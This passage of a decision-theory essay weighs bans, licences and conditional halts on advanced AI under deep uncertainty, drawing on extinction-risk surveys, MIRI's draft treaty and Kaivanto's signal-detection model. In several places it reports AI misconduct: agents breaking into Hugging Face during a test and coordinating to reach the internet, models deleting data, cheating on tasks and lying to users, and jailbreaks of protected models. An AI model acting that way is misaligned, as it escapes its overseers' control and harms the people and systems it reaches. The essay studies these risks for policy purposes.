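If anyone could estimate the probability of catastrophe reasonably well, most of the need for maximin and minimax regret would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can. They are computer scientists who write AI Snake Oil, the blog Tokson was answering. They think there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

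An insurer estimates the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no such reference class. People have tried using the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. A good theory can sometimes replace missing records. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones because the system is purely physical. There is no comparable theory of technological progress or government, so forecasters are left with their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

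Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is little reason to trust their forecasts of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. If the two forecast different sets of events, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the better one to reliably get a better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. If they forecast the same events, it would still take nearly 100,000, by a rough calculation.

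They suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so guessing high is safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that the state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson rejects this principle because he thinks it would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also thinks each component of an extinction scenario has precedents. AI already beats people at chess and Go, one system deleted the data it had been told to sort quickly, and other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since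 people came to dominate the planet.

These precedents make the components more believable, but they don't establish how likely each one is. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI more capable than humans at 50% to 90%, the chance that it escapes control at 20% to 80%, and the chance that it then causes extinction at 1% to 50%. (These figures are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.) Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.1%, and multiplying the highest gives 36%. Tokson is right that estimation isn't futile, since 0.1% is very different from zero. But the range is so wide that a ban could be either a serious mistake or clearly justified.

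Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not imply that governments should leave AI alone. If nobody can estimate p, the first of Rawls's conditions for maximin is met. Aryeh Englander, a reader who commented on AI Snake Oil, noted that unreliable forecasts also make it hard to claim that restrictions are unnecessary. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let others check who has been right. People can check forecasts of next year's AI systems this way, but if extinction occurred, nobody would be left to check the forecasts of it.

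### What surveys and forecasters report

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (September 2026) is the most recent large survey of AI researchers and the fourth in a series that began in 2016. Its answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian-language report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. The organisers asked for the chance that future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

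In the running example, a ban beats unrestricted use when p is above 10%, so these researchers would split almost evenly between the two. The near-even split is a coincidence of the invented payoffs, but it shows that a median gives little guidance when opinions differ so widely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Tokson claims that most experts put the risk at 10% or more. That claim probably comes from this survey, and it holds only for the wording that produced the 51% figure. The median estimate was 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* presents this as a sign that the finding is robust.

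The same researchers are less consistent about dates. In the 2024 round, they expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042 (the median year for a 50% chance), but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. The two questions differ, but that difference doesn't easily explain a 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a similar gap in the previous round, and warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. The 2024 sample probably also contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

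The choice of respondents can affect the estimate more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to nearly the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models. Their agreement with the human median adds little evidence, because the models have probably learned from text that discusses the surveys. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey want to slow or stop the most advanced development. That result is weak evidence about the probability, because someone could want this with p at 1% or at 50%.

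Forecasting tournaments give participants time and incentives to think harder. In late 2022, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on other questions) spend months debating the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds.

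In late spring 2026, the institute returned to AI catastrophe with a question about a different disaster, one that kills at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek-language *Bloomberg* article reports the question and concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high. Some 800 million deaths would be an unprecedented horror, but humanity could recover, so the ruin argument would not apply.

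Superforecasters are no longer more sceptical than experts about the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from spring 2026 of when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected 2028 and the median expert 2030. This may not have raised the superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think people will keep control.

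The highest figures come from people inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* that 10% within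 a decade is not unreasonable, but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

These people answered different questions. Irving gave no date, and Williams assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's assumption fits the payoff table, where p is the chance of catastrophe if people use the capability freely. The surveys have no such condition, so respondents may have allowed for governments stepping in. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has a 20% chance without government action, and that governments have a 50% chance of preventing it, should answer 10%, but p is 20%. Survey answers may therefore understate p, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that other biases make them too high.

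### How large the loss would have to be

A government can work out what each range implies without first deciding whom to believe. Gamma-maximin uses the top of the range to evaluate Allow, and minimax regret uses the midpoint to choose between Ban and Allow. At a probability p, the ban has the higher expected value if the loss L is more than (1 − p)/p times the gain G. For the range between the two medians from 2022, 0.38% to 3%, the loss must be more than about 32 times the gain (0.97/0.03) under Gamma-maximin, and about 58 times under minimax regret, because the midpoint is 1.69%. The last column below shows how large the loss must be for the ban to be better at every probability in the range.

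| Range for p | Gamma-maximin bans if L/G is above | Minimax regret bans if L/G is above | Ban better throughout if L/G is above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.38% to 3% (medians of superforecasters and AI experts, 2022) | 32 | 58 | 262 |
| 0.25% to 12% (middle half of AI experts, 2022) | 7.3 | 15.3 | 399 |
| 0.38% to 10% (superforecasters, 2022, to AI researchers, 2024) | 9 | 18.3 | 262 |
| 10% to 70% (named insiders, 2026) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 9 |

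With the running example's ratio of 9, the government would allow the capability under both rules in the first row and ban it under both in the last. In the second row, it would ban the capability only under Gamma-maximin.

Suppose Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are inflated, and the true range is a tenth of the one in the table's first row. Minimax regret would then favor a ban over unrestricted use only if extinction were at least about 591 times worse than losing the benefits of AI, instead of 58 times. Someone who thinks it is thousands of times worse would still choose the ban, and someone who thinks it is 50 times worse would reject the ban under either range. For many people, the size of the loss will therefore matter more than whether p is 0.2% or 2%.

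None of these ratios applies when a licence is available. With the running example's payoffs, the licence has a higher expected value than the ban throughout the first three ranges, so none of the rules for credal sets would lead to a ban. Only the insiders' range goes above 42.9%. For that range, Gamma-maximin leads to a ban, while minimax regret still leads to a licence.

### Scenarios and the incidents of 2026

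Asking more people for a number is unlikely to narrow these ranges much. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) instead start by asking which dangers to consider. They argue that much of what could go wrong with advanced AI has neither happened nor been imagined, and that analysts tend to expect only what they have already seen. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate each one's likelihood and cost. Decision makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise.

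Their model comes from terrorism insurance. In 2024, the American government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amounts of explosive and radioactive caesium and the wind direction. No such attack had occurred, but insurers could work out which buildings and workers it would affect.

In Carpenter and colleagues' model, every catastrophe is unimagined, imagined but not yet observed, or observed. Writing scenarios moves some catastrophes from the first category to the second. In Dominitz and Manski's terms, it takes them out of the residual state and gives them a label and approximate payoffs, which should make the residual state less important. It can also reduce fear, because a vague disaster can seem likely until someone has to write down each step and an underwriter has to price it. Carpenter and colleagues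 want the scenario writers and the underwriters to be independent of each other, presumably because people who have invented a scenario are poor judges of its probability. They don't claim that the method removes deep uncertainty.

The method probably helps least with extinction. The insurers knew how explosives damage buildings and what the buildings were worth, and they didn't have to estimate how likely the attack was because the government had specified it. An underwriter asked to price a takeover by superintelligence would have no such knowledge and would have to rely on the subjective guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. The method looks more promising for harms on the scale of a large cyberattack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes a step in this direction by asking 272 experts from 37 countries to divide probability among different levels of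 harm in the next five years, each with a description of the damage. A government could use such answers to fill in several rows for lesser catastrophes, which the table now groups into one state.

Some of those lesser harms have now happened. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. About 700 agents took part, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Insider.gr reports that hundreds of them coordinated to reach the open internet. Other AI companies then disclosed similar incidents. Before that summer, a group of AI agents attacking an outside company on their own initiative was an imagined catastrophe. Now that it has happened, anyone who gives it a low probability for the coming years has to explain why it won't happen again.

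The incidents are also evidence about the chance of extinction, because escaping control is one of the steps towards it. In the earlier example with three components and invented ranges, suppose the break-in led everyone to raise the minimum chance of a highly capable system escaping control from 20% to 60%. The lowest estimate of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the highest would stay at 36%. Nothing would change under Gamma-maximin, and the midpoint used under minimax regret would rise by a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the last component, whether a system beyond human control could and would kill everyone, and a break-in at a software company provides little evidence about that.

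## Why an outright ban and not a licence or a temporary halt?

A high probability of catastrophe doesn't justify a ban if a licence would contain most of the damage. In the running example, minimax regret leads to a licence even when p ranges from 10% to 70%, because the safeguards limit the loss to 80. Someone who wants an outright ban therefore has to explain why a licence would fail and why a temporary halt would not be enough.

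### If safeguards let the damage through

Suppose a licensed capability would cause a loss of 600 in a catastrophe instead of 80. The licence's largest regret rises to 600, compared with 100 for the ban, so a government that minimises regret bans the capability. The licence's expected value becomes 60 − 660p, which is above zero only if p is below 9.1%, and at those probabilities unrestricted use does better still. The licence is then never the best option, and the ban is best whenever p is above 10%. Intermediate losses give intermediate results:

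| Licence's loss in a catastrophe | Choice under minimax regret | Licence has the highest expected value | Ban has the highest expected value |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 80 | Licence | 4.7% to 42.9% | Above 42.9% |
| 200 | Ban | 5.4% to 23.1% | Above 23.1% |
| 400 | Ban | 7.4% to 13.0% | Above 13.0% |
| 600 | Ban | Never | Above 10% |

The licence stops being the minimax-regret choice once its loss reaches 100, but by expected value it remains the best option for some values of p until that loss reaches 540.

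In practice, officials are more likely to be unsure whether safeguards will work than to know that the safeguards will let through a loss of 600. Let f be the chance that the safeguards fail completely in a catastrophe, which brings the full loss of 900. The licence's expected loss in a catastrophe is then 80 + 820f. If f is 10%, the ban has the highest expected value only when p is above 27%. The licence has the highest expected value for some values of p unless f exceeds 56%. Maximin and minimax regret both lead to a ban once complete failure is listed as a possible state, however unlikely it is, so the choice of rule matters most when safeguards are good but imperfect.

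Recent evidence shows that safeguards are imperfect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a test in which people with strong incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output. They succeeded on many of the ten test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) reports that models also cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. The break-in at Hugging Face was also a failure of control.

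These failures make it hard to believe that f is close to zero for more capable systems. But they don't show that f is above 56%, and none caused a loss close to catastrophic. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect much harder problems to appear only when systems are so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. If so, anyone who judges the danger from experience with today's safeguards will underestimate it. The researchers accept that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because nobody, including a regulator, knows how to make it safe. Their argument is much weaker for a capability whose failures a regulator could observe and correct.

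### Waiting in order to learn

So far the government has made one choice and kept to it. If it can instead learn more and choose again, waiting has value because it keeps the choice open. Economists call this option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a version of it, "quasi-option value", in 1974 with the example of developing a wilderness. Kaivanto (2025) summarises their reasoning in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*. If society preserves the land and later learns that preservation brings little benefit, it can still develop it. If it develops the land first and then learns that preservation would have been better, it cannot undo the development.

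*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turned this into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an option to prevent it later. Paying for that option makes sense only if they might use it.

Suppose a government bans the capability until research reveals whether it is safe. If the capability turns out to be safe, the government lifts the ban and society gains 90 instead of 100 because of the delay. If it turns out to be catastrophic, the ban stays and the payoff is 0.

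| Option | Capability proves safe | Capability proves catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Conditional ban | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Licence | 60 | −80 | 80 |
| Allow | 100 | −900 | 900 |

The conditional ban weakly dominates the permanent one, since it is just as good in a catastrophe and better if the capability is safe. It also has by far the smallest largest regret. Its expected value is 90(1 − p), which is higher than that of unrestricted use if

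90 − 90p > 100 − 1,000p

so p has to be above 10/910, or about 1.1%. At a p of 10%, where a permanent ban and unrestricted use are both worth 0, the conditional ban is worth 81. Maximin alone can't separate the two bans because both have a worst payoff of 0, so its followers need the additional principle that one should reject dominated options.

The conditional ban also does better than the licence in both states, but only because the delay loses little value. If the halt lasted for decades and reduced the gain from a safe capability by 70, to 30, the licence would have the higher expected value when p was below 27.3%.

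Greater uncertainty doesn't always strengthen the case for waiting. Kaivanto reports a 2000 model by Gollier and colleagues in which today's actions can irreversibly increase later risks. In this model, more scientific uncertainty makes society more cautious early on if its "absolute prudence" (a measure of how strongly people save against an uncertain future) is at least twice its absolute risk aversion. For the utility function used earlier to compare levels of risk aversion, this condition holds only if γ is at most 1. If γ is higher, more uncertainty might still make society more cautious, but the condition no longer guarantees it.

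The word "irreversible" also covers more than lost options. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, notes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time doesn't run backwards, and distinguishes the loss of option value from the loss of something unique. Extinction involves both losses. But the death of a patient whom a faster cure would have saved is also the loss of something unique, so irreversibility gives some reason to hurry as well as to wait.

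### When the halt doesn't work as planned

The conditional ban in the table does so well because of the assumptions that people learn what they need to know during the halt, that everyone complies with it, and that governments can lift it.

If research has only a one-in-five chance of settling the question, and the ban continues otherwise, the conditional ban's expected value falls to 18(1 − p). It beats unrestricted use only if p is above 8.4%, and beats the licence only if p is above 34.4%. Under minimax regret, the government has to consider the state in which the capability is safe but nobody ever establishes that it is. The conditional ban's regret in that state is 100, the same as a permanent ban's, so the government issues the licence if its safeguards cap the loss at 80.

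The result also depends on what happens if the time limit arrives before anyone learns whether the capability is safe. If the ban continues, the government never does worse than under a permanent ban. If the ban lapses, the payoffs are 90 for a safe capability and about −900 for a catastrophic one, which is worse than allowing the capability from the start in one state and no better in the other. A fixed pause that ends without new information only delays the benefits, unless developers use the time to build better safeguards.

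A conditional ban that governments are never willing to lift becomes a permanent ban, with payoffs of 0 in both states. People who favour a licence or unrestricted use have good reason to worry about this. But it isn't a reason to prefer an outright ban, which is certain to have the same result.

Secret or foreign development can defeat any kind of ban, and the risk grows the longer the ban lasts. If someone has a 1% chance each year of building the forbidden system, the chance is about 5% over five years and 39% over fifty. A halt in one country may not last long enough for anyone to learn anything from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer might need a couple of years to catch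 up.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues offer their draft treaty as an example of what the prohibition demanded in the *Statement on Superintelligence* could look like. Although its purpose is a ban, it combines all the options in the running example. It sorts training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

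| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

For the middle band, the full 2025 draft text requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and either side can refuse. The treaty's technical body can halt an approved run if it shows worrying capabilities. It can also authorise exceptions, including for runs above the upper limit, for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. People could keep using existing models.

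The upper limit is strict enough to forbid new training runs of a size that companies have already exceeded. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system. *Article I* of another version of the treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, gives the same uncertainty as its reason for forbidding activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, as well as superintelligence itself. Limits on computation alone would also fail if researchers found more efficient methods, so Scher and colleagues' treaty restricts some research too. They acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

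They want the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend), a consensus that the methods would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't know how hard the problem is and want an agreement that could last for decades. On this view, the loss from delay may be far more than 10, and the case for the halt depends on how likely it is to produce an answer.

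The treaty has no end date and would be difficult to leave. Under *Article XV* on the If Anyone Builds It website, a country may withdraw only if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips. After withdrawing, it would still be subject to action by the remaining members if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

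Finke reviewed nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its goal. They mostly set out how an unhappy member can leave. He compared several ways to decide when to relax limits on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but is little indication of whether the danger has passed. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope would be a more accurate test but harder to verify. A period without AI accidents is a poor test, because someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an accident, and because AI that is safe under the limits might not be safe without them.

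Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Members could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. He chose this notice period so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up.

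The two proposals differ in what happens if nobody can tell whether development is safe. In the MIRI draft, changes need consensus between the United States and China, so the restrictions stay if they disagree. Under Finke's proposal, a disagreement could end the restrictions. If p is still well above 10% after five years and no adequate licence is available, the MIRI default does better in the running example. But Finke argues that governments are less likely to join, or to keep, an agreement that leaves them no way out.

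### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies have adopted policies that resemble conditional bans. The companies name a dangerous capability, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, and say which safeguards they need before developing or releasing a model that has it. Such thresholds describe the danger more directly than a limit on computation. Finke thinks that international limits based on capabilities might not need conditions for lifting them, because they would forbid only what is dangerous. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that remain reliable when developers have an incentive to stay just below them.

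Companies can also easily change the policies. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). The new condition makes sense for a company that believes a less careful rival would overtake it, but it makes a pause least likely when competition is closest and companies are most tempted to take risks.

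This is stronger evidence against relying on voluntary promises than against conditional bans in general. Anthropic could have abandoned an unconditional promise just as easily. A law or treaty with the same threshold would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove much of the reason to abandon the threshold.

### Sandboxes and the red-light zone

Kaivanto's paper helps to explain when a government should stop waiting for evidence and impose a ban. He uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how much evidence to require when mistakes have different costs. A regulator can ban a harmless technology or permit a harmful one. In a choice between Ban and Allow, the first mistake costs 100 and the second costs 900. Let l be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more probable a test result is if the capability is catastrophic than if it is safe. The regulator should ban the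 capability when

l > [(1 − p)/p] × (100/900)

If p is 50%, the right-hand side is one ninth, so the regulator permits the capability only after a result that a safe capability is at least nine times as likely to produce as a catastrophic one.

How often that happens depends on the quality of the test. Kaivanto measures quality by d′, the distance between the average scores of harmless and harmful technologies, in standard deviations. With his formulas, normally distributed scores and p at 50%, the results are:

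| Quality of the test (d′) | Safe capabilities banned | Catastrophic capabilities banned |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 | 96% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 54% | 98% |
| 3 | 22% | 99% |

In the top row, the test is so weak that hardly any result could change the decision. Kaivanto calls this a red light, and the regulator should impose the ban without waiting for better science. The light is green when wrongly banning the technology would be so much worse than wrongly permitting it that the regulator should permit it at once. In the amber zone between them, the regulator waits and monitors. If tests provide no information, the amber zone disappears, and with the running example's payoffs the regulator bans the capability whenever p is above 10%.

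Ordinary weighing of harms and benefits can justify an outright ban if harm is likely or severe and tests are poor. This is a better argument for banning superintelligence than maximin, because it explains why tests don't help now and what would have to change for the ban to be lifted. Under what Kaivanto calls the super-strong precautionary principle, the ban would instead stay until science ruled out the damage, which in practice means permanently.

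Regulatory sandboxes are designed for the amber zone. A regulator lets a company try out a product on a small scale, usually for about six months, and watches what happens. The small scale and short duration limit the damage from a mistake while the regulator and the company learn. Britain's medicines regulator launched a sandbox called AI Airlock in 2024 for AI used as a medical device.

Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models. These models have so many possible uses that nobody can list the harms of wrongly permitting them, and people can run copies anywhere. A sandbox also has to contain the system inside it. We can reasonably expect it to contain software that reads medical scans, but the attack on Hugging Face makes it doubtful that it can contain agents able to break into other companies' computers.

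### Policies that do acceptably in many states

Researchers who plan for deep uncertainty often give up looking for the best policy. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in many possible futures, find the conditions under which it does badly, revise it and try again. Water planners have used the method to prepare for an uncertain climate. In *Tough enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad examine robust satisficing, the decision rule behind much of this work. It favours the policy that gives an acceptable result across the widest range of states of the world, even if another policy would do better in some of them.

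To apply it to the running example, suppose that safeguards might fail and that a government might lift a conditional ban by mistake:

| Option | Safe | Catastrophic, all controls work | Catastrophic, safeguards fail | Catastrophic, ban lifted by mistake |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional ban | 90 | 0 | 0 | −900 |
| Licence | 60 | −80 | −600 | −80 |
| Allow | 100 | −900 | −900 | −900 |

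A result counts as acceptable here if its payoff is within 90 of the best available. Allowing the capability is acceptable in only one state. Each of the other options is acceptable in three states and fails in one. The ban fails if the capability is safe, the licence if safeguards fail, and the conditional ban if the government lifts it by mistake.

Splitting the safe state in two, according to why the capability is safe, would break the tie against the ban, which would then be acceptable in three of five states while the other two options would be acceptable in four. Splitting the state in which safeguards fail would count against the licence instead. Mogensen and Thorstad raise a general form of this worry. They ask whether robust satisficing seems plausible only because people tacitly assume that a policy that succeeds in more states is more likely to succeed. They also ask why anyone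 should settle for an acceptable result instead of seeking the best policy by a standard that already rewards robustness. The method is more useful for showing planners how each option fails, so that they can repair it, than for choosing between a ban and a licence.

MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* follows similar reasoning, though without Lempert's simulations. It suggests that countries first build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to monitor AI development and stop it. Countries could agree on this without agreeing that a halt is necessary, and a government that never needed the switch would lose little. The switch would also help against terrorism and other dangers, so it might appeal to people who don't expect extinction.

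The off switch alone works only if someone uses it in time. Suppose it costs 5 to build and prevents the entire loss if a warning comes before the catastrophe, but none of it otherwise. If p is 10%, building the switch and waiting for a warning beats the conditional ban, which costs 10, only if a timely warning is at least 96% likely. If p is 2%, a 73% chance is enough. MIRI says nobody can count on such a warning, and recommends the off switch as a first step where a halt is not yet politically possible.

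Scher and colleagues add practical reasons not to wait. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. AI chips will also have spread further by then, and secret facilities may exist.

### The case for a simple rule

Every flexible arrangement needs somebody to decide when to relax it, and that person may decide wrongly. Let e be the chance that officials lift a conditional ban on a capability that is in fact catastrophic. Its expected value is then 90(1 − p) − 900ep, so it beats a permanent ban only if

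e < (1 − p)/(10p)

If p is 20%, officials can be wrong up to 40% of the time and the conditional ban is still better. If p is 50%, the limit is 10%, and if p is 80%, it is 2.5%. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and officials are easily swayed therefore has good reason to prefer an outright ban. A strict follower of maximin will prefer it for any e above zero, because a mistaken release brings the full loss.

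Officials would face pressure to relax the limits or let them lapse. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet the conditions for relaxing limits on AI, whether or not they have dealt with the danger that prompted those limits. A fixed end date would also give everyone who wants the limits to lapse a date to focus their campaigning on. If developers expected a pause to end on schedule, they could spend it preparing to move faster afterwards. Anthropic's decision shows that competition can weaken a commitment even at a company that campaigns for caution.

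A simple ban is easier to defend against this kind of pressure because people can see when someone breaks it, without having to judge whether a safety test was convincing or an alignment method has a long enough record. But a government that would give in to companies over a conditional ban might also repeal an outright one, or fill it with exceptions. The MIRI draft already allows exceptions, which the United States or China can veto.

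A simple numerical limit on training computation would also become less effective over time, because training methods keep improving. If the trend that Scher and colleagues cite continued for five years, a training run at the treaty's limit could produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computation to train today. The draft treaty therefore lets its technical body propose new limits. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it.
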